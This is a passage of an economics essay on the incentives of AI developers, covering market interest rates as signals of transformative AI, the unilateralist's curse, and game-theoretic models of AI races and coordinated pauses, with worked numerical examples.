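Here ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 8%, because lenders may not be alive to be repaid. Without the extinction risk, an AI boom with growth of 30% a year raises it to 31%, because people who expect to be rich have little reason to save.

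When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AI would probably not transform the world in that time, or the market was badly wrong. Their own data, from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries, support the link between interest rates and expected growth. For the link between interest rates and the risk of death, they relied on theory and other people's research. That link may be weaker than their model implies, because someone who fears extinction but thinks survival more likely still expects to repay his debts, so he may not borrow much.

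Interest rates also cannot show whether investors are hopeful or afraid. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi showed that "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (an end to scarcity) have the same effect on asset prices in a standard model, because extra money is worth nothing to people who are dead or already have everything they want.

In a revised version of the study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Around these dates, yields on long-term American government bonds fell, in some cases by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In the standard model, this means that each release lowered either expected yearly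 growth by about 0.05 points or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. If the falls were due entirely to a lower chance of doom or bliss, the 30 releases would have reduced that chance by almost 3 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 3%. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations.

One explanation is that investors expect AI to improve the American government's finances, which would make its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* supports this explanation. Another is that the gains from AI will go to a minority, so the people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer. In a model from a paper by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to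 11%. But Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), had the opposite result. In that model, a household's wealth when transformative AI is invented determines how much of the automated labour it controls, and interest rates rise substantially before then.

Estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have in fact risen by about one point since 2020. However, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found that the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI news, and described the overall rise as a puzzle. Share prices are no easier to interpret, since faster growth may raise them while a risk of extinction lowers them. In a model by Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, investors buy AI shares as protection in case AI takes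 their income, and a higher chance of extinction makes this protection less valuable. (AI agents wrote most of that paper, and Chen lists several errors in it.)

The developer's incentives are much the same whichever explanation is right. A chemical plant that might explode pays more for insurance than a safe one. But even if investors priced the risk of extinction perfectly, interest rates would rise for everybody, and the developer causing the risk would face no larger an increase than any other borrower.

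### Good intentions and the unilateralist's curse

Even if money played no part and everyone able to build the technology wanted only what is best for the world, they might still go ahead too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any one of several people or groups can do something that affects everyone. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

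In the model, each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value V plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If N actors make independent errors with the cumulative distribution F, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose a harmful project has a true value of −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution. A single actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that five actors all hold back is 0.84^5, or 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time.

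| Actors able to go ahead | Chance that someone does, if the value is −1 | Chance that someone does, if the value is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

In this model, the most optimistic actor decides the outcome, and that actor's error tends to be larger when there are more actors. This happens even though nobody is selfish or biased and the estimates are right on average. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the observation that the winner of an auction may have paid too much.

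The figures assume that the actors' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake, they would all go ahead 16% of the time, the same rate as a single actor. AI developers share a good deal of evidence, so the true figure for five of them is probably between 16% and the figure for independent errors. The model also assumes that the project has the same value whoever carries it out, and that no actor learns anything from the others' decisions to hold back.

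Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would be less ready to act alone, to cancel out the bias. Their suggestions include sharing evidence and reasoning, although the actors may still disagree afterwards, and the information is sometimes dangerous to share. An actor who cannot consult the others can still reason that, if nobody else has gone ahead, its own estimate is probably the highest, and can set a stricter standard. If good and bad projects are equally common, four actors should each require an estimate of at least 1 before going ahead. This reduces the chance that one of them launches a project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

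They can also leave the decision to the group. If five of them voted, a majority would approve the project worth −1 only 3% of the time. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. A conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for restarting the work. But it is hard to say who should take part. As Bostrom and colleagues noted, a vote among those able to build a technology leaves out people who never learned how because they thought it was a bad idea. Requiring everyone to agree would cause the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic actor could block a good project.

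*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history might seem to support this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most officials with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent thought so strongly that a bias towards action may have been useful. The historical record is also a poor guide to existential risk, because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

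### How much is honest disagreement?

A developer that goes ahead may believe that the danger is small. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median response was a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. They add that most economists were less worried. The survey is old, and its respondents may not have been typical, but informed people clearly disagreed about the danger.

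Disagreement of this kind is not a market failure. In the example of the $50tn catastrophe, a developer that sincerely puts the risk below 1 in 25,000 can skip the $1bn precaution in good conscience, because by its own estimate the precaution would cost more than it would save the world. If it puts the risk above 1 in 250, its own possible losses justify the expense. Between those odds, it believes the precaution is worth buying for the world but still does better by not buying it. Even a developer far more optimistic than its critics could therefore spend too little on safety by its own standards.

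In practice the two explanations overlap. People who think a technology is very dangerous are less likely to start a company to build it, so its developers tend to be optimists even before they have money at stake. Once they have money at stake, they have a reason to keep believing the technology is safe, and they may pay for much of the research on its safety, as the lead industry did.

It is harder to explain why a developer would go ahead if it agreed with the median researcher in the 2022 survey, who put the risk at 10%. Its expected loss would be $50bn, against a profit of $10bn, so neither greed nor optimism would lead it to go ahead. It would do so only if it expected a much larger profit or believed that someone else would build the technology anyway.

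## How much does a race add to the danger?

A developer can prevent a catastrophe by not building the technology if it has no rivals, but if it has rivals, holding back may only give one of them the lead. Economists studied this kind of pressure long before AI, in patent races, where the worst a contestant risked was wasted money.

### Races that waste money

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm spends money on research at the start, which gives it a fixed chance of success in each later year. The first to succeed takes the whole prize, and the others lose what they spent.

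Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $10bn. Each succeeds at a rate of 0.25 a year, so the first success takes two years on average, and both discount the future at 5% a year. If one firm doubles its rate, its chance of winning rises from a half to two-thirds and the average wait falls to 16 months. That firm gains $1.7bn, but the two firms together gain only about $0.3bn, from getting the prize sooner. The other $1.4bn comes from the rival, whose chance of winning has fallen to a third.

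Each firm therefore spends more on speed than the earlier invention is worth. The table below continues the example, assuming a firm must spend four times as much to double its success rate.

| | Each firm spends | All firms spend | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms that maximise their joint profit | $0.34bn | $0.67bn | 46 months |
| Two firms that race | $1.24bn | $2.48bn | 24 months |
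| Four firms that race | $0.90bn | $3.61bn | 14 months |

Loury found the same pattern under more general conditions. When rivals join, each firm spends less because it is less likely to win, but the first success still comes sooner. Too many firms also enter the race, because each newcomer ignores how much it lowers the others' chances of winning. Firms may keep entering until no profit is left.

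Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the best pace for society. They warned of "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking", where risk-taking means choosing an uncertain line of research, not endangering anyone. Some duplication is useful, since several attempts are more likely to succeed than one. But according to *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, so many firms can take part that there is too much research in total, even when each firm does too little.

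The example leaves out users' gains, which developers also ignore, so a race to develop an ordinary invention may still do more good than harm. Racing to develop a dangerous technology also leaves less time to make it safe.

### Races that reward carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race in which a team can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

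Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose that a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But if it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, the reduction has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

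s = μ/(en)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en. More teams make this worse because each is less likely to win. A team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about how safe its own AI would have been.

The other two cases are those in which each team knows only its own capability and in which everyone knows everything. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

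| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how strong it is can consider only the average chance that cutting safety will decide the race, but a team that knows it is weak can see that it will win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it sets its safety according to the size of its lead. If the second team is close behind, the leader can take almost no precautions without losing.

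These results have exceptions. Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two teams, e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private knowledge. Adding competitors can also reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

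The model leaves out people outside the race, and a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for the others. All the danger comes from the wish to win, so if e is 0, every team chooses complete safety. Even a developer with everything to lose may therefore take risks once it has rivals. Nobody has measured e or μ for a real industry, so the model can show which conditions make a race more dangerous, but not how dangerous any actual race is.

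### The price of a month's delay

In a November 2026 working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much safety a developer must gain before it will accept one more month of delay. Gan models several developers working towards the same milestone, each with its own computers. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each has a business of some value, and one also wins a prize, such as market leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it.

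Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe. Reducing the cumulative hazard by 0.01 makes survival 1% more likely and so raises every developer's expected value by 1%.

Suppose that a common rule makes every developer take a month longer, and let V be the resulting fall in cumulative hazard. The wait costs each developer r, the monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive a month later. Nobody gains or loses ground and the prize still goes to one of them, so the prize makes no difference. The developers are better off if

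V ≥ r

Now suppose that one of N developers considers waiting alone. Its own work causes only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by V/N. It still loses r by waiting, and it also falls a month behind. Let k be the value of a head start, so that each month of lead raises a developer's odds against any one rival by about a fraction k. Let p be the prize's share of everything the industry will be worth. Falling a month behind then costs the developer a fraction k(N − 1)p/N of its expected value, so it will wait only if

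V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's result:

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

A month of delay is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the right-hand side. In Gan's main example there are three developers, r is 0.25% a month, k is 7.5% and p is one half. These figures would apply, for example, if each developer had a business worth $1tn and the prize were worth $3tn. While the three are level, each expects $2tn: $1tn from its own business and $1tn from a one-third chance of the prize. If one of them waits a month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which costs it $50bn. Receiving its profits later costs it another $5bn.

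The delay must therefore lower the risk enough to be worth $55bn to the developer, or 2.75% of its $2tn. Since a delay by one developer brings only a third of the benefit of a delay by all three, V has to be at least three times that, or 8.25%. If all three waited together, each would lose only the $5bn, and a V of 0.25% would be enough. Racing developers therefore turn down any delay that would cut cumulative hazard by less than 8.3% a month, although together they would accept one that cut it by 0.3%.

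| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest | k(N − 1)p | 7.50 |
| Total | Nr + k(N − 1)p | 8.25 |

The hazard externality in this table includes only the harm that one developer's speed does to the other developers, not losses to the rest of the world. The patent race had a similar contest part, since most of what a firm gained by hurrying came from its rival. In Gan's model, developers compete for the prize by accepting more danger as well as by spending money.

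### From the hurdle to the risk of catastrophe

To turn the hurdles into probabilities, Gan needed to know how hazard depends on speed. The calculation covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each developer's computing capacity doubles every six months. At full speed, a developer uses half of that capacity for capability research, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers.

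Slower progress gives safety research more time, so developers reach each level of capability better prepared. It also keeps a dangerous system in use for longer at each level. In Gan's main example the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the risk. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the exposure, and they would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

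The results for three developers are as follows. (Gan does not report the length of the period for the second row, but it follows from one of the formulas.)

| | Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
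| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of computing in the last row is so small because capacity grows quickly in the model, which lets a developer do much less research and still not arrive much later. Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.

Gan's common rule maximizes the developers' combined profits, so in this scenario they would want to take almost four times as long for purely selfish reasons. The best rule would be even more cautious if it also counted everyone else's losses, and less cautious if it counted what customers gain from better AI. Getting most of the benefit also requires a long delay. If the developers could delay by no more than a year, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

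The contest's share of the 69-point difference between 75% and 6% depends on whether we remove the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference. If we remove the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65%.

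The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that bears only a third of the hazard it causes will respond three times as strongly to any reason for hurrying, including the prize. Without the hazard externality, the contest part of the hurdle would be 2.5% rather than 7.5%, so the figure in the earlier table reflects both the contest and the externality.

Publishing research would remove both forces, at least in an ideal case. If every developer published its findings on capability at once, none could get ahead, and each developer's research would speed up the others and add to their hazard as well as its own. Gan shows that they would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. This is consistent with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because the teams in their model learn who is ahead but cannot copy the leader. In practice,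 publication would fall short of Gan's ideal because developers could delay it or withhold some of the work, and the findings would also reach foreign competitors.

### A scenario, not an estimate

None of these percentages is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgement. Gan assumed that racing developers would use half of their computing for capability research, and chose the value of k to produce that share.

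The contest part of the hurdle is therefore what remains after subtracting the other parts. At the assumed speed, a month of delay would cut cumulative hazard by 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality can explain why developers would turn down a delay that cut hazard by up to 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5%. But in a real industry, this remainder would also include any other reason for going fast. For example, developers who believed that the danger was much smaller might choose the same speed with a weaker contest, or with none.

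The resulting value of k is at least not extreme. It implies that a developer one year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three were level. If arriving first mattered half as much, the developers would take 29 months and the risk would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would go as fast as the model allows, and the risk would be 81%.

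The assumed level of danger matters more for the explanation. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which was the estimate of another forecasting group, Samotsvety, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for racing developers | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Hurdle compared with the common rule's | 33 times | 6.9 times |
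| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the difference, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the difference, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At the lower level of danger, a month of delay prevents less harm, so less pressure can explain why developers refuse it. Discounting and the hazard externality still total 0.75%, now nearly half of the hurdle. On average, the hazard externality then accounts for more of the difference than the contest does.

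The method stops working if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because developers would then go faster than Gan assumes even with no prize to win. In surveys cited in the paper, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5–10%. These estimates are not directly comparable with the 12% threshold because they also cover futures in which nobody races at full speed, and Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher. But someone who puts the risk at 5–10% even in a full-speed race cannot use these results to attribute that risk to the contest.

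The method also fails if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no value of k then leads developers to choose the assumed speed. If k stays at 7.5%, developers race as fast as they can through a period that would last nine months at the assumed speed. They finish it in seven months, and the risk is 77%. If the period would last 36 months at full speed, developers under a common rule would take 84 months, and the risk would fall to 4%.

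The formula for the hurdle is easy to check by hand, but the probabilities are harder to verify because they depend on a simulation. Gan used AI software to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

In Gan's model, developers always want to reach the milestone and choose only how fast to pursue it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that firms may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when they would be better off if nobody built it. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to get there first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

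As more firms compete, each shifts resources from safety to speed, which increases the danger. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms keep racing.

Suppose, for example, that building AGI safely would earn the winner $60bn, and that a catastrophe would destroy each firm's existing business, worth $100bn. Winning is worth the risk only if the chance of catastrophe is below 37.5%. If competition pushes that chance up to 50%, a firm that builds AGI has an expected gain of $30bn and an expected loss of $50bn, a net loss of $20bn.

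A firm with no rivals would stop. But if two other firms are going to build AGI anyway, a third firm that stays out still faces the 50% chance of losing its business and has no chance of winning the prize, so its expected loss is $50bn. If it joins as an equal competitor, it has a one-third chance of winning, which is worth $10bn and reduces its expected loss to $40bn. The firm therefore does better by joining, even though all three would be better off if none of them built AGI.

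This reasoning depends on how much the third firm adds to the danger. If its entry would raise the chance of catastrophe above about 58%, the firm would do better to stay out. "Someone else will build it anyway" is therefore a reason to take part only if the firm also believes that its own entry, and the hurry this causes among the others, will not make catastrophe much more likely.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which treats AGI as an investment that firms can make sooner or later. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. The result applies to races in which the winner gets a large prize and later firms get little. Firms would have less reason to rush if the second and third to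 finish could also build good businesses.

In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe affects firms "whether they're in the market or not". The article suggests that this may be why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. Their behaviour fits the model, but it would also fit a sincere belief that their own company is the most careful.

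### Does it matter how many developers there are?

In most of these models, more competitors make a race faster or more dangerous, but the models' assumptions about what an extra competitor adds to the race are very different.

| Model | What a competitor gives up to go faster | What an extra competitor brings | Effect of an extra competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loury | Money | Its own money | Each firm spends less, but success comes sooner |
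| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety | A capability set by chance | Usually more danger |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Safety | No new resources, since the industry's total is fixed | More of the total goes to speed, and the danger rises |
| Gan | Service to customers | Its own computers | Each developer demands a larger cut in hazard before it will wait |

A fixed total is a reasonable assumption when advanced chips or skilled researchers are scarce and a new company can grow only by taking them from others. Gan's assumption is reasonable when investors are willing to pay for additional computers. A new developer probably takes some resources from others and adds some to the total.

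With Gan's figures, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two developers would take 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would use all the computing that the model allows for capability research and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe.

These figures assume that three developers working at a given speed are no more dangerous in total than two, so all the extra risk comes from the change in incentives. Gan also tried assuming that each developer adds its own hazard. Each may then slow down as more join, because the contest part of the hurdle is greatest with three developers. The total risk still rose with each additional developer, up to the five Gan tested.

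Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that letting AI companies merge improves welfare under some conditions, but that the effect of restricting their resources depends on how many firms there are. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore do harm if there are few firms, though it could help if there are many.

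Making a head start less valuable can also weaken a race. In Gan's main example, going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while keeping all three and halving the value of a head start lowers it to 49%. A head start is worth less when customers can easily switch to a product that arrives later.

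## Under what conditions would rivals stop together?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. In another session he suggested a slightly slower pace, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world. But Amodei said it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement "where they slow down and we slow down". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, a newsletter article on these remarks, describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this common description of the race.

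In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In a coordination game, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Hassabis's answer fits both games, since in each of them everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race. To tell which game the companies are in, we would need to know what his company would do if its rivals had already stopped.

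### A game for two firms

Suppose two equally advanced firms must each decide whether to stop or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each is worth 100 if both stop. If only one races, it is worth 110 and its rival 90. If both race, neither gets ahead and each is worth 100. But any racing, whether by one firm or by both, ruins both of them with probability p. A firm can therefore expect to be worth:

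| | If the rival stops | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 100 | 90 × (1 − p) |
| It races | 110 × (1 − p) | 100 × (1 − p) |

A firm does better by racing if its rival races, however large p is, because the danger is the same either way and the firm is choosing between 100 from racing and 90 from stopping. If the rival has stopped, the firm can remove the danger by stopping too. Racing is then better only if 110 × (1 − p) is more than 100, so p must be below 1/11, or about 9%.

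With p at 5%, a lone racer expects 104.5. Each firm therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up with 95 instead of 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With p at 20%, a lone racer expects only 88, so neither firm wants to race alone. But a firm that expects its rival to race gets 80 by racing and 72 by stopping, so it races too. This is a coordination game, in which either both firms stop or both race.

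The difference matters for any agreement between them. At 5%, each firm would break a promise to stop as soon as it believed the other's promise, so they would need someone to enforce it. At 20%, each would keep its promise if it thought the other was likely enough to do the same. The confidence it needs is (1 − p)/(10p), which falls quickly as the danger grows:

| Chance of ruin if anyone races | Worth of racing alone | Worth of racing together | Confidence a firm needs before it will stop |
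|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 104.5 | 95 | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | 99 | 90 | 90% |
| 20% | 88 | 80 | 40% |
| 50% | 55 | 50 | 10% |

### Why a bigger disaster might not deter anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argued more pessimistically that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. He called this the cancellation effect.

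In Tan's model, the first side to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V to its owner. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side D. If the winner takes everything, the two sides can expect:

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I.

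Suppose I is $10bn, π is 80% and D is $100bn. A side would rather lead than follow once the system is worth more than $12.5bn, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only above $37.5bn. The suicide region described earlier lies between these two figures. If D doubles to $200bn, the upper figure rises to $62.5bn and the lower one does not change. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without deterring either side.

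Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive if the other side also fears retaliation. Waiting is then worth roughly zero instead of −(1 − π)D, so the harm no longer cancels out when the country compares striking with waiting. With the same figures, a first strike would have to be worth $37.5bn to be the better choice, or $62.5bn if the harm doubled.

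The two cases differ only in what happens to a side that waits. Tan assumes that the rival of a waiting side will deploy anyway, which is the right-hand column of the table for two firms. He defends this by saying that his model begins when the race is already under way and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, starts earlier, when each side can still choose whether to race. According to Tan's summary, it finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The game for two firms has the same condition. A lone racer stands to gain 10 but has a chance p of losing 110, so stopping together is stable if 110p exceeds 10. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial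 General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly concludes that cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

These results are compatible with Tan's. The size of the disaster matters to a firm unless it is certain its rival will go ahead. If racing had a 50% chance of ending in ruin, a firm would do better to stop even if it thought the chance of its rival stopping was only slightly above 1 in 10. Firms that believe a race is unstoppable can therefore keep racing when the danger would otherwise have led them to stop.

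### When a second racer adds to the risk

The harm also cancels only if two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that each racer independently has a 20% chance of causing ruin. If both race, the chance of avoiding ruin is 64%, so each firm expects 64. A firm that stops while its rival races expects 90 × 80%, or 72. Stopping is now better whatever the rival does, and neither firm needs to trust the other. This happens as long as the second racer raises the total risk from 20% to more than 28%.

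How much risk a second developer adds depends on how similar the two developers' systems are. Two developers with different designs could have two different accidents. But if both rely on the same methods, a hidden flaw in one system is probably present in the other, so the second developer adds less risk.

A second racer may also be dangerous because it hurries the first. Suppose a lone racer has time to be careful and causes ruin only 5% of the time, while two racers cause it 20% of the time. A firm facing a racing rival gets 85.5 by stopping and 80 by racing, so it would rather stop. But if its rival stops, it gets 104.5 by racing alone. Each firm therefore wants the other to stop, a situation game theorists call a game of chicken. One developer will probably continue, more carefully, but the firms may take dangerous risks while they settle which one it will be.

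In Tan's model, safety improves with time, but the model leaves out the extra time a rival gains when the other side holds back. If holding back let the rival raise its chance of a safe system from 80% to 90%, a side would prefer to lead only if the system were worth at least $25bn, twice the previous threshold. Doubling the harm would raise the threshold to $37.5bn, so a worse disaster would deter a side from leading after all.

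Tan considers rivals that disagree about who is safer. A developer that puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75% has an extra reason to go first, because it believes that doing so reduces the risk to the world. With D at $100bn, this belief lowers how much the system must be worth before the developer would rather lead, from $12.5bn to $6.25bn. With D at $200bn, it would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from deploying one. The developers that most fear a catastrophe and most trust themselves may therefore be in the greatest hurry. Two rivals can each sincerely believe that they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

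For similar reasons, Tan expects that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change what the sides stand to gain or lose. This seems too strong, because a limited disaster might also make developers doubt their own safety measures, or make each expect the others to stop. In the game for two firms, raising the perceived risk from 5% to 20% turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

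### Seeing the other firm stop

In these games each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whereas real developers choose repeatedly and can watch one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each advancing at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard depends on how far the leading technology has advanced, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

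In one of their examples, a firm weighs the profit from progress against the hazard. Progress makes the firm's own product more valuable, which raises its profits at a rate of 30% a year. If its rival is making no progress, the firm also takes customers from it, which at first adds another 50%. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by about half every year.

Two firms that could commit to stopping on the same day would stop when the hazard reached 30% a year. Neither gains customers when both advance, so beyond that point their expected losses from a disaster would exceed the profits from another year of progress. They would reach that point after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. A firm that thinks only about getting ahead of a rival that stands still would continue until the hazard reached 80% a year. That would take three and a half years, by which time the chance of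 disaster would be 78%.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the firms never go beyond this later point. From then on, a firm whose rival has stopped does better to stop too, so each firm knows it can end the race by stopping and has no reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that the leading firm never stops before the point where it would have stopped if its rival had never started. In the example, that point comes after 1.9 years, when the chance of disaster is 44%.

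Even with perfect information, the firms stop later than both would like. Early in the race, each would carry on if the other stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma. They can stop together only if they survive until the danger has grown enough to turn the race into a coordination game.

### When the news arrives late

A firm that stops first falls behind, and it remains in danger until its rival notices and stops too. If each firm would race until it noticed the other had stopped, and noticing took long enough, neither would gain by stopping first. Both could then keep racing until disaster, although they might still stop if each expected the other to.

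When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, the race always ends, provided that the hazard and the harm from a rival's progress stay within certain limits. But each firm would rather stop second, so both keep going for a while past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh show that this delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the time it takes to notice a stop.

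If the danger is severe, the rival need not learn very quickly that a firm has stopped. In their numerical example, racing firms would survive for only a year on average, if we treat the model's arbitrary unit of time as a year. A firm would still do better to stop first even if its rival took up to 15 years on average to notice. The rival would then have only about a 6% chance of noticing before disaster struck, but a future in which both have stopped is worth more than eight times as much as racing on.

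### How much trust is enough?

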